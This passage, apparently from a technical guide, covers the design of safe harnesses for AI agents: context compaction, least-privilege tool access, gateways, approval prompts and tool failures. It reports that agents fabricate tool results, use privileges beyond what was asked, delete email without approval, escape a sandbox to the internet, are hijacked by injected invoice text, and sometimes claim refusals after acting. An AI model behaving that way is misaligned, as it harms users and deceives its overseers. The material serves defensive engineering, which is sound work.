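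An agent can also fail to write a summary at all. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a fault in training an agent to work in a command-line terminal. The requested summary length didn't match the context budget, and 98.3 per cent of attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness then fell back on a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated finished work, the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs reached their time limits.

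The runs continued and produced results, so nothing looked broken, and an observer could have taken the extra turns for greater persistence. Yang and colleagues warn that penalising long runs would have left the actual fault in place. The figures come from one training campaign, so they don't indicate how often deployed agents have this problem. Even so, they show why the harness should record every failed summary and what it used instead. Pausing the invoice agent's run after two failures would be safer than continuing with a fragment.

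### Room to reason

VG and PS found that compaction could improve results, for a reason they hadn't expected. They work for Bud Ecosystem, which makes the compaction software they tested. Their agent attempted each of 100 software faults twice with compaction and twice without. It used Qwen3.8-27B, a reasoning model with a context window of 49,429 tokens. The harness began compacting at 22,410 tokens, less than half the window.

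Of the 200 runs without compaction, 102 ended because the model used up the remaining window while reasoning about a single step. Only 2 ended because the conversation itself had outgrown the window. At the last successful step, the prompt typically contained just 17,800 tokens. Compaction left more space for reasoning, but 85 of the 200 compacted runs still ended because the model ran out of space while reasoning about a single step.

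Among pairs of runs in which at least one was long enough to trigger compaction, compaction raised the success rate from 41.2 to 52.9 per cent (p = 0.043). The success rate on short runs hardly changed. Runs with and without compaction used almost the same number of tokens in total, but the compacted runs solved more tasks, so they used 13 per cent fewer tokens per success. The statistical evidence is weak. VG and PS added 40 tasks to check their first result, and the gain on those tasks was similar in size but not significant on its own.

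The benefit also depended on timing. In a second experiment with a slightly larger window, compacting at 24,000 tokens raised success on long runs by 13.9 points, though with only 25 tasks this could be chance. At a 48,000-token threshold, only 4 of 50 runs compacted, because most of the others ended first. Each summary in the main experiment took a median of 161 seconds to write, and when VG and PS limited runs to 45 minutes, the improvement disappeared. Operators who add compaction may therefore also need to extend the time limit.

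Only the 27-billion-parameter model was constrained by its room to reason. An 8-billion-parameter model submitted its answers after about ten turns, nearly half of them empty, and almost never needed compaction. The smallest models may benefit for another reason. In an earlier test of recall, a model with 1.2 billion parameters answered 17.6 per cent of questions correctly with the full history, 24.7 per cent with a truncated one and 33.5 per cent after compaction. It evidently handled long texts so badly that shortening the history improved its answers.

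The AppWorld results are consistent with these because the two studies compared compaction with different alternatives. Min and colleagues found that compaction did worse than keeping a full history that the model could still use, while VG and PS found that it did better than runs that often ended for lack of room. With a 1-million-token window, the invoice agent can still use its full history, so its operator should compact only if the savings justify the extra mistakes. If the window is 200,000 tokens, the agent can't finish the run without compaction.

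The harness should start compacting the agent's context while there is still room for the next step. If the agent may generate 30,000 tokens of reasoning in one step and a tool may return another 10,000, a harness with a 200,000-token context window should start no later than 160,000 tokens. It should start earlier if the agent keeps working while another process writes the summary.

### Checking summaries before the agent relies on them

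Researchers have proposed several ways to make shortened histories more reliable. The reported gains come from the developers' own tests, mostly on small models or with small budgets.

Chen and colleagues' system, Slipstream, tests a summary of the agent's history against the agent's own next steps. In ordinary compaction, the agent waits for the summary and then depends on it, so there is no record of what it would have done with the full history. Slipstream lets the agent continue with the full history while another process writes the summary. The agent has usually completed two to four more steps by the time the summary is ready. A judging model checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps relied on and supports the same plan. If it doesn't, the system repairs the summary before the agent starts using it.

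On SWE-bench Verified, this method raised the success rate by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction, with the largest gain taking a small Qwen model from 20.4 to 29.2 per cent. On BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, the gains were 1.3 to 4.6 points. Runs also finished 11 to 40 per cent sooner because the agent no longer waited. When Chen and colleagues removed the check and kept the parallel process, runs were still faster but no more accurate, so the check accounts for the gain in accuracy. A model with only 3 billion parameters did the checking about as well as the agent's own model.

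The judge rejected 5.4 to 8.5 per cent of the summaries on SWE-bench. The harness typically compacted after about a fifth of a normal run's length. If a run includes five compactions, rejections at those rates would affect roughly a quarter to a third of all runs, which may be enough to explain a gain of almost 9 points.

The check can miss the loss of a standing rule because it can detect a missing fact only if the agent uses that fact in the next few steps. For example, the summary could omit the rule against emailing suppliers with open legal disputes and still pass if no such supplier comes up until 15 steps after the compaction.

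Min and colleagues did the checking before deployment. They selected 12 compaction points, had the model write three summaries at each, and let the agent continue from each summary. They ranked the summaries by how many rejected or repeated actions followed. A model then compared the best and worst summary from each point and rewrote the instructions for summarising. On the 168 test tasks, the new instructions raised MiniMax-M3's average success from 71.4 to 77.1 per cent and the share of tasks solved in both runs from 59.5 to 67.3 per cent. With the same instructions, Kimi-K2.7-Code improved from 46.1 to 84.5 per cent, slightly above its result with the full history. An operator can apply this method once and reuse the instructions at no extra cost per run, though the evidence comes from one benchmark and two models.

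### Removing what the summariser made up

A summary can also do harm by adding to the record. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected the summarising instructions from 29 agent systems and found requests for decisions or next steps in 21 of them. The summarising model therefore has to interpret the task as well as record what happened, and the agent later treats both the interpretation and the record as established fact.

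Researchers examined 667 summaries from OpenClaw's procedure, using a judging model to look for the source of each entry in the tool results or the previous summary. Nearly all the identifiers, such as names and numbers, had a source. But 67.7 per cent of the unfinished tasks listed in the summaries had none, nor did 86.1 per cent of the user requests described as pending. These percentages are upper limits, because the judging model tended to miss sources that existed.

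Min and Chen then traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was acting on a particular entry in the summary. Fifteen of those entries had restated a condition of the task in a way that changed its meaning. In one case, the user wanted to answer a friend's request for certain movie titles. The summary recorded this as a plan to send the friend the list of movies, and the agent sent every title it had found. The researchers used language models to trace the failures, so the counts are less certain than the pattern.

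One remedy is to delete entries without a source after every compaction and leave the rest unchanged. A separate judge identifies these entries, at a cost of less than $0.002 per task. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, pruning raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 64.3 to 73.2 per cent, compared with 78.6 per cent with the full history. Across two models and two sets of tasks, that share rose by 2.1 to 8.9 points, although average success fell by a point in one of the four settings. When the summarising model judged its own entries, three of the four results were worse than with no pruning.

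Entries with a source were right only slightly more often than those without (92.2 per cent against 90.6 per cent), so pruning entries without a source removes many true statements. In one task, pruning deleted a note that a text message should go only to newly registered people. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the restriction from the original instruction, but MiniMax-M3 didn't and failed two of three runs.

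This could be dangerous for the invoice agent. The dispute rule comes from the operator, not a tool result, so a judge that accepts only tool results and earlier summaries as sources might delete it. The method is reasonable only if the agent still receives the original instructions in full, as it did in Min and Chen's tests. In a long conversation with many user messages, the harness would have to treat those messages as sources too, which the researchers haven't tested.

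### Choosing when to compact and what to drop

A fixed threshold can interrupt the agent at a bad moment, for example after it has found three of the four facts it needs. Li, Zhang and colleagues instead let the model decide when to summarize. At regular intervals, their harness prompts the model to judge whether the agent has just completed a subtask and to quote evidence from the history. If it has, the agent writes a summary and continues from it. If the agent is in the middle of a derivation or stuck, the harness keeps the history unchanged.

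On competition mathematics, this method beat summaries at fixed intervals in 11 of 12 comparisons with similar token use. For Qwen3.5-9B, the average rose from 40.1 to 47.3 per cent. The researchers report a gain of up to 18.1 points over no compaction. Much of that gain probably comes from longer reasoning, because the runs without compaction used about 16,000 tokens per question and the others used up to 93,000. On search tasks, they report scores 5 to 9 points higher than without compaction, at 30 to 70 per cent lower cost.

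The questions in the harness are essential. When models had only a compacting tool and no guidance, some used it at unhelpful moments and others hardly used it at all. Devoto and colleagues found that, without an explicit threshold, three of their four models compacted far too early. The invoice agent's harness could prompt for a summary after each completed supplier, so that the model doesn't have to judge when to compact, and keep a token threshold as a backup.

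*Beyond Compaction* avoids summaries of the whole history. The agent labels each part of its work as exploration, such as searching and reading, or as action, such as editing a file. When it starts an action, it also lists the explorations that the action depends on. Once the history exceeds its budget, ordinary software removes text in a fixed order without calling a model:

1. The software starts with the oldest finished action, because its effects persist outside the history.
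2. It turns to an exploration only when no action remains that it can remove, and never while the history still contains an action that depends on that exploration.
3. Within each part it deletes long lists and search results first, then smaller tool results, and finally the whole part. For explorations, it deletes the model's reasoning before any of these.

The software never removes the user's messages. If it can't meet the budget without removing them, it reports the problem. This protects the dispute rule if the rule came from the user, so structured eviction is attractive for work with standing instructions.

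This order of removal works less well for the invoice agent's emails. A sent email is an action with lasting effects, so its record would be among the first removed. A coding agent can open a file to see whether it has already made a change, but the invoice agent can check for a sent email only if it has access to its outbox. Without that access, it might write to the same supplier twice. The method also relies on accurate labels. Frequent removals change the beginning of the prompt, so the provider can reuse less cached text.

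According to the paper, one agent completed 89 tasks in a single 80-million-token session with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with separate sessions. This claim comes from the developers themselves and covers only one session, so it doesn't establish that other agents would label their work equally well, or that the method would do better than starting a new session for each task.

### Instructions that disappear

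In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, described on the social network X how an OpenClaw agent had deleted email from her inbox. She had told it to wait for her approval before acting. By her account, this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the harness compacted the history and lost her instruction. The agent then began deleting messages without asking.

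Nobody independently confirmed that compaction was the cause. The explanation is plausible, since several of the faulty summaries described above came from OpenClaw's own procedure. But an agent can also ignore an instruction still in its context, and the result would look the same from outside. Her account also illustrates how a short test can mislead, because a test that never fills the context can't show what compaction does to a rule.

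A controlled test would put a rule into an agent's history and compare how often the agent broke it with the full history and with a compacted one. Neither of the AppWorld studies did exactly this, but some of their results come close. One of Min and Chen's tasks asked the agent to copy the previous day's habit log, except that the user hadn't meditated that day. The summary changed this to a decision to leave out meditation, and the agent deleted the line instead of changing the answer to "no". It failed two of three runs, but succeeded in all three after the researchers pruned the faulty entry. Chen and colleagues describe a coding agent told to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. The summary changed this to removing the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program.

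In these cases the rules changed meaning, whereas the rule Yue described vanished, and this difference affects the remedy. The harness can restore a vanished rule by inserting the original wording after every compaction. It should keep binding instructions in a separate block that the summariser can't edit, and add to it any new ones the user gives during the run.

Inserting the rule again is necessary but not always enough. In 15 of the 35 failed runs in Min and Chen's study, the agent followed a distorted version of the task from the summary, even though the original task stayed in the prompt the whole time. An operator should therefore rely on text alone only for rules that the agent can break without serious consequences. Software outside the model, which doesn't depend on what the agent remembers, has to enforce the others. For example, the invoice agent's email tool can check each address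 against the list of disputed suppliers and block any match, and a mail system can require a person's approval for deletions.

Testing can't replace this protection, because it can miss rare failures. If the agent follows the dispute rule in all 60 test batches that go through compaction, the true failure rate could still be almost 5 per cent. At that rate, about 50 of the next 1,000 batches would include a forbidden email.

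## Choosing which tools and resources the agent may use

An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have, even if it has forgotten something or tries to follow instructions in a forged invoice. The operator therefore lists every action the task requires and grants the narrowest version of a tool that can perform each one. For every other action, the operator leaves out the tool, blocks the action with a rule, or has the agent ask a person.

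### Least privilege

Least privilege means that a person or program should have only the access it needs to do its job. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, considers this principle at least as important for agents as for traditional software. Agents act faster and on a larger scale than people, so excessive access can do more damage. But an agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). Least privilege is harder to apply to agents partly because users can ask a model to do almost anything, whereas an ordinary program performs a known set of functions.

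The invoice agent has a single recurring job, so its operator can write down what it needs.

| What the task requires | What the operator grants | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up purchase orders | A read-only database account for the purchase-order table | Changing any record, reading payroll or other tables |
| Reading invoices and saving results | One folder, with the invoices write-protected | All other files |
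| Asking suppliers about mismatches | Email to addresses in the supplier register, after a person approves | New addresses, suppliers with open disputes |

Each of these limits stops a different attack. Read-only access prevents the agent from changing suppliers' bank details when it reads a forged invoice. If the invoice contains an instruction to send purchase orders to an unknown address, the email tool blocks the message. But an instruction to send one genuine supplier another supplier's prices passes the address check, and only the person approving the email can stop it. The register of approved addresses has to come from the company's own records, because a list the agent compiled from invoices would include the forger's address.

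Read-only access can still be too broad. For example, a purchase-order table may contain bank details that the agent never needs. In an AWS sample design for agents that query company data, the database restricts access by row and column, and software between the agent and the database can remove sensitive data from the results.

An operator shouldn't offer a powerful tool alongside a narrow one and expect the agent to choose the narrow one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check caught the mismatch. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies this tendency and tries to correct it through instructions and training. The instructions are to retry a tool at the same level of access before turning to a more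 powerful one, because a temporary fault doesn't justify using an administrator's account. Removing the more powerful tool is safer than relying on instructions or training.

### Leaving a tool out, refusing and asking

If the operator leaves a tool out, its description never appears in the prompt, and the agent may not know that such a tool exists. This suits tools the task never requires, such as a payment tool for the invoice agent. It also prevents a hostile instruction from getting the agent to use the tool. But the agent gets no explanation, so it may report only that it found no way to do something.

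An operator can also supply a tool for only part of a run. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools an agent can see as its standing authority, and argues that an agent should receive high-risk tools only when the task calls for them. For example, the operator could withhold the invoice agent's email tool until the agent finds a mismatch. However, adding a tool during a run can make cached text unusable, as changing a task budget does.

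Rules that refuse certain calls suit a tool that is acceptable for some uses but not others. Each refusal uses up a step, but the agent learns that a boundary exists, which it would not learn if the tool were missing.

Asking a person for approval is suited to actions that the task requires but no simple rule can judge, especially if they are hard to undo. The harness doesn't call the model while it waits for an answer, so the delay isn't visible to the agent. The agent then receives either the tool's normal result or a refusal. Approval takes a person's time and attention, and a run can stall if nobody answers.

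An operator can simply allow actions that are easy to inspect and reverse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets the agent edit files inside its project without a check, because people can review the changes afterwards through version control. The operator could likewise let the invoice agent edit its results spreadsheet if the system keeps old versions.

### Allowlists, credentials and rate limits

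An allowlist specifies what the agent may use and blocks everything else. An operator can build a list of allowed commands from logs of normal runs, then remove entries that are too powerful. For example, a rule that permits any Python program permits almost anything, because the agent can write its own. Anthropic found that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule to let certain commands run without a permission prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow arbitrary code. Claude Code's automated mode ignores these broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

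An allowlist of network addresses limits where an agent can send data as well as where it can get it. The invoice agent needs access only to the database and the mail server. An operator who adds general web access for convenience should treat it as a way to send data out, because a request for a web page can contain information.

A credential, such as a password or access token, should expire soon after the agent finishes, so that a copy left in a log is useless by the next day. For a run that takes 40 minutes, for example, an hour is enough. A credential that expires during a run will cause a working tool to fail, so the software that issues it must be able to renew it while the run is active. That software can also attach the credential to the agent's requests, which keeps it out of the model's context.

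AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* warns that if the harness doesn't pass on the user's identity, every request has the agent's permissions instead of the user's. A junior clerk could then use the agent to get records that the clerk isn't allowed to see.

Rate limits restrict how often an agent can repeat a wrong action, but they don't prevent the first one. The operator of the invoice agent might allow two emails a minute and 15 per run. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends slowing agents down when overall use is high and stopping individual runs that go out of control. It also recommends a separate cap on tool calls, partly because the outside service may charge for each one.

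### Rules at a gateway outside the model

Compaction can drop a rule from the prompt, and hostile text might persuade the model to ignore it. AWS therefore recommends a gateway, software between the agent and its tools that checks every call before the tool runs. The gateway applies the same rule to the same call each time, whatever led the agent to make it.

AWS's gateway blocks any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call always overrides one that permits it. Rules can depend on who is using the agent, what the call contains and the time of day. In AWS's example, clinicians can reschedule appointments only for their own patients. For the invoice agent, one rule could permit email to any address in the supplier register, and another could forbid email to any supplier with an open dispute. If someone later adds a disputed supplier to the register by mistake, the gateway still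 blocks emails to that supplier.

A new rule can stop legitimate work, so AWS offers a trial mode in which the gateway records what it would have refused but lets every call through. The operator can run a week of invoices in this mode, correct the rules and then enforce them. AWS also advises reviewing permissions every quarter and removing those the agent hasn't used. AWS sells this gateway, but the argument for checks outside the model applies equally to one the operator builds.

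A gateway has no effect on calls that don't pass through it, so the operator must also close any direct connection from the agent's machine to the database. The gateway must also be able to identify what each call does. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out that detailed rules don't suit agents that operate a browser or a whole computer. If the invoice agent worked by clicking through a supplier's website, the gateway would receive a click at certain coordinates, with no indication of whether it confirmed a payment. A tool that only looks up an order is much easier to control.

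### Measured protection and lost work

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measured both the protection and the drawbacks of narrower access. The study used AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents handle simulated email, chat, travel and banking tasks while attackers plant instructions in the text that tools return. For each task, a model read the user's request and the tool catalogue, then listed the tools the task should need. It made the list before anyone opened a document, so planted text couldn't add to it. Shavit then replayed recorded runs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o and checked each tool call against the list for its task.

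| Rule | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks blocked | Harmless tasks blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 45.7% | – | – |
| Listed tools only | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Same, but lookups of the user's own data always allowed | 9.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Same, with limits on what each call may contain | 4.3% | 8.8% | 25.4% |
| Same, with a required order of steps | 2.0% | 23.2% | 31.6% |

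An attack counts as successful here if the rules would have missed its first harmful step, such as sending a message. The list of tools provided most of the protection. Allowing lookups of the user's own data nearly halved the number of blocked tasks without letting more attacks succeed, because an attacker gains little from a lookup unless the agent then sends or changes something. But when Shavit also exempted fetching web pages under the strictest rules, the attack success rate rose from 2.0 to 5.8 per cent.

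The required order was not worth adding, since it stopped a further 2.3 per cent of attacks but blocked another 14.4 per cent of harmless tasks. Most of the tasks blocked by the simple list failed because the model had left out a tool they needed. The model's lists averaged 4.1 tools, chosen from catalogues of 11 to 28. The operator of the invoice agent can compile a better list from many finished runs of the same job.

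Replaying old runs overstates both how many attacks a tool limit stops and how many user tasks it prevents. It assumes that an agent gives up after a refusal, when it might find another route to the attacker's goal or another way to finish the user's task. Live runs of a similar defence suggest that the loss of completed tasks can be small. In AgentDojo's own tool filter, a model chooses the relevant tools before the agent starts, and the harness leaves out the rest. The filter cut the attack success rate from 45.7 to 6.5 per cent, and the agent completed 69.7 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 67.1 per cent without it. A detector that looked for hostile text stopped almost as many attacks, but the agent completed only 42.1 per cent of harmless tasks.

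All these figures come from an old model that was easy to mislead. When Shavit tried the same attack on GPT-5.2, it failed in all 20 runs, so the test couldn't show whether a defence would reduce the success rate. Twenty runs can't rule out a true rate as high as 14 per cent, and other tests of recent models found much higher rates. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) found that attacks on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time when the agents chose their actions one at a time. Making agents plan first lowered the rate for three of the four models tested.

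The same attacks can also succeed at very different rates against different models. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attack attempts against each of several coding agents. With no permission checks, 19.03 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with an average of 0.09 per cent against Anthropic's latest models. An automated review of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions reduced the success rate against it to 5.83 per cent. The benefit of a restriction therefore depends on how vulnerable the model is to the attack, and an operator can't know in advance what an attacker will try. Least privilege also limits the damage from the agent's own mistakes, which these tests don't measure.

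### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That doesn't prove the users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when a request gives them something substantial to judge.

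Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused the request. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

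The experiment may exaggerate people's carelessness, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own. Anthropic also published the results to support making the automated check the default. Even so, the decline during a session is good evidence against asking often, because the conditions were just as artificial at the start as at the end.

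Clear boundaries can remove many of these prompts. In Shavit's strictest version, 32 of the 73 harmless calls that the rules flagged were lookups of the user's own data. If each flag had led to an approval request, allowing such lookups in advance would have removed 44 per cent of the unnecessary requests. The reduction would be larger for the invoice agent. In an illustrative batch of 60 invoices that takes 180 tool calls, six of them emails, asking only about emails would cut the number of prompts from 180 to six. The harness could also present the six drafts together, each beside its invoice and purchase order, so that the approver can check the draft against them.

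People may not read even six prompts carefully, since the testers approved five out of six dangerous commands early in their sessions. Rules should therefore block whatever they can before a request reaches a person, and a second model can check some of the rest. Anthropic's automated check blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, but it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic doesn't recommend it as a substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

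The information a checking model receives affects its judgement. Anthropic's checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. It performed worse when Anthropic included them. Shavit's reviewing model also received no tool output. It correctly released 23 of the 73 harmless calls that the rules had flagged, and wrongly released 1 of 238 hostile ones. Hostile text can still reach these models through the content of a call, such as the body of an email. Shavit didn't test attacks aimed at the reviewer.

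### Wording a refusal

A refusal message should include what the system refused, whether retrying can help and what to do instead. "Error 403", a common code for a forbidden request, gives none of this information. The agent can't tell whether the address is wrong, the mail server is busy or the operator has forbidden the email. Better messages for the invoice agent might read as follows.

| Reason | Message to the agent |
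|---|---|
| Unknown address | Email not sent. This address is not in the supplier register. Retrying will not help, and no other address may be used. List the invoice under "needs a person" and continue with the next one. |
| Rate limit | Email not sent. The limit is two emails a minute. Save the draft, reconcile the next invoice, then send this email again. |
| Approver declined | Email not sent. The approver says the amount is wrong. Check it against the purchase order and submit a corrected draft once. |

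The harness should write these messages itself and never copy invoice text into them. Otherwise, a forger's words could appear to come from the operator. The approver's reason is safe to include because it comes from a trusted person.

When Anthropic's coding harness refuses an action, it gives the agent the reason and instructs it to find a safer path without trying to work around the block. Letting the agent continue matters because even an accurate check will sometimes refuse a legitimate action. If 0.4 per cent of harmless calls were refused and the invoice agent made 60 calls that needed checking, about a fifth of its runs would include at least one mistaken refusal. Ending the run at every refusal would lose the whole batch each time, rather than a single step.

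Anthropic's harness stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in total, then asks the user, or ends the run if nobody is there to ask. An operator may need to adapt this rule, because three consecutive invoices from unregistered suppliers would end an overnight run of the invoice agent, even if the agent had handled each refusal correctly. The harness could instead count only repeated attempts at the same refused action.

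### OpenAI's suspension of tool use

OpenAI imposed the widest restriction of this kind in September 2026, when it suspended tool use by its most capable models. It had taken a narrower step that summer, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a July security evaluation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from working on any research job that could run code or use tools with internet access. It later restored a more limited way to run code and assessed jobs individually before letting them resume. It also reduced standing privileges, access rights that stay active even when nobody is using them.

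In September, a research model gained limited internet access from an environment that should have had none. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and inference (running a model to produce output) that involved tool use by its frontier models, 吕 (2026) reported in *OpenAI暂停工具调用训练* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A model without tools can only produce text, so the suspension stopped harmless work as well as dangerous work. Operators can avoid this by giving each tool its own off switch. If the invoice agent starts sending wrong emails, its operator can remove its email access and let it keep reconciling invoices.

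The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI ended the 11-day suspension of training and internal use on 1 October, after using teams of agents to test its defences and fixing the weaknesses they found. Internet access remained barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several further vulnerabilities from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

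OpenAI has since made the ban on internet access its standing policy for training. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. Models gain broader access as they move from research to employee use and then to public release, and OpenAI requires a safety review before each move.

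## What agents do when a tool they need fails or is refused

Suppose the invoice agent queries the purchase-order database and gets an error. It can retry the query, use another permitted tool, ask a person, stop and report the problem, or make up the missing order and continue. Making up a result is always wrong. The choice among the other options depends on whether the fault is temporary, whether someone refused the request on purpose, and whether another permitted source has the same information.

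### Matching the response to the fault

A temporary fault, such as a time-out or a locked database, often clears without help, so the agent should retry. If each retry has an even chance of working, at least one will succeed 75 per cent of the time with two retries and 88 per cent of the time with three. Repeating the call does not change a refusal, such as a denied permission. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, give a supervising model similar rules: one or two retries for a temporary fault, none for a refusal, and one for damaged or incomplete data.

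| Result of the tool call | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Time-out while reading an order | Retry once or twice, then go on to the next invoice and come back later |
| Permission denied | Don't retry. Use another source only if the operator has approved it, or report the problem |
| Order number not found | Search for the correct number. If nothing matches, list the invoice as unmatched |
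| Only part of the order table arrives | Request the rest once, then treat the data as unavailable |
| Time-out while sending an email | Check the outbox before sending again |

The last row differs because the agent is sending an email rather than looking something up. Repeating a lookup is harmless, but after a time-out the agent can't tell whether the email went out, so retrying without checking could send it twice.

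Asking a person is best when one is available and can settle the matter quickly, for example by choosing between two similar orders. If the agent is working overnight with no one to ask, it should report the invoice as unresolved and continue with the rest of the batch. The harness can also retry failed lookups itself, which saves the agent steps.

### Invented results

Kaynar and colleagues tested how agents respond to faults on a working computer system. Their agents had eight tools for reading and writing real files, querying databases, contacting a local web server and running a limited set of commands. Software made a chosen call fail in one of nine ways. Three faults were temporary, with a 50 per cent chance of clearing at each retry, and six were permanent. Each of the 30 tasks had another route to the answer, so an agent could still succeed after a permanent fault.

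Four agents attempted the tasks in 2,100 runs with faults. A judging model compared each final answer with the known answer and sorted the runs into correct answers, invented results and honest failures. An invented result was any wrong or unsupported value that the agent presented as fact. An honest failure was a report that the data was unavailable, or no result.

| Model | Invented result | Honest failure | Correct |
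|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was right almost as often as DeepSeek V4 but invented results more than three times as often. An operator who measured only accuracy would miss this difference.

The type of fault mattered even more than the model. When a tool returned only part of the data without an error, 38.3 per cent of runs ended in an invented result. When the operating system denied permission, 15.3 per cent did, and 78.1 per cent ended in an honest failure. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue "across all rows". The correct total was $48,750.

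Kaynar and colleagues found that, when a fault was permanent, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times invented results in 7.0 per cent of runs, compared with 20.7 per cent for those that retried it once or not at all. This doesn't prove that retrying makes agents honest, because runs with many retries also tended to involve different faults from runs with few. The researchers' explanation is that agents usually accept incomplete data the first time they see it and never notice a problem.

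A second experiment supports this explanation more directly. The researchers kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned.

| What the tool returned | Correct | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the data, with no error | 42.0% | 35.2% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% |

Operators can apply this finding when they build tools. If the purchase-order query returns at most 100 rows, it should also return the total number of matching rows, or return an error when more than 100 match. Otherwise the invoice agent might report that dozens of suppliers billed for orders that don't exist.

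### Checking the agent's answer

Kaynar and colleagues lowered the rate of invented results from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent by instructing agents to report missing data and never make up a value, with almost no loss of correct answers. The instruction worked best when the tool had returned a visible error. On incomplete data the rate rose from 38 to 40 per cent, because agents don't report gaps they haven't detected. Reasoning before each action also helped, and removing it raised the rate of invented results to 25.6 per cent.

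The most effective method combined a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with ordinary software that checked the final answer. After the first error, the second model reviewed the run at every step and could send the agent a correction. The software then checked whether the answer's main figures appeared in the tools' output and recalculated sums, averages and counts. If a figure had no source, the agent got one chance to revise its answer. Correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent, and invented results fell to 10.8 per cent.

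An earlier version asked a model whether the answer was invented. It rejected 46 wrong answers and 39 correct ones, so it was hardly better than chance at choosing which to reject. Comparing figures with tool output is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

The full system still left invented results in 32.1 per cent of runs with incomplete data. A total based on half a table passes the check because every row came from a tool. In most of these runs the second model never intervened, because it began work only after an error. It also added an average of 6.4 model calls per run to the agent's 11 steps.

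For the invoice agent, a simple count would catch what this system missed. If the batch contains 60 invoices, the harness can require 60 rows in the report, each with either an order number that exists in the database or the reason the agent couldn't find one.

### Stopping when the tools can't do the job

Sometimes an agent has no other way to complete a task and should stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise this, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, the agent can complete one version but should stop on the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing or failing tool. An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the first version and stops on the second, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

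An agent stops properly only if it ends the run by explicitly refusing or asking for clarification. Stopping silently doesn't count, and neither does taking the critical action while expressing doubts. For tasks that change something, software checks whether the agent took the action, and a judging model reads the agent's final message.

The benchmark covers eight reasons to stop, two of which concern tools. The table gives the share of pairs that selected models passed.

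| Model | Tool missing from the start | Tool fails during the run | All eight reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7% | 49.2% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 66.3% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.4% | 76.1% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.6% | 41.1% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 62.3% | 33.0% |
| Average of 17 models | 67% | 56% | 45.7% |

These scores also include failures on the normal version of a task. In pairs whose normal version the model completed, the 17 models stopped properly about three quarters of the time on average, both when a tool was missing and when it failed. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 stopped every time a tool failed, but each result is based on only about 20 tasks, with one attempt per task.

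How agents fail to stop matters to an operator as much as how often they fail. Across all eight reasons for stopping, agents stopped properly in 59.9 per cent of the runs that called for it. In 17.8 per cent, the agent took no harmful action but didn't explain that it had stopped. In 19.7 per cent, it continued as if nothing were wrong. In the remaining 2.6 per cent, it acted first and then claimed to have refused. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for example, made $500 transfers after acknowledging that a required verification tool was missing.

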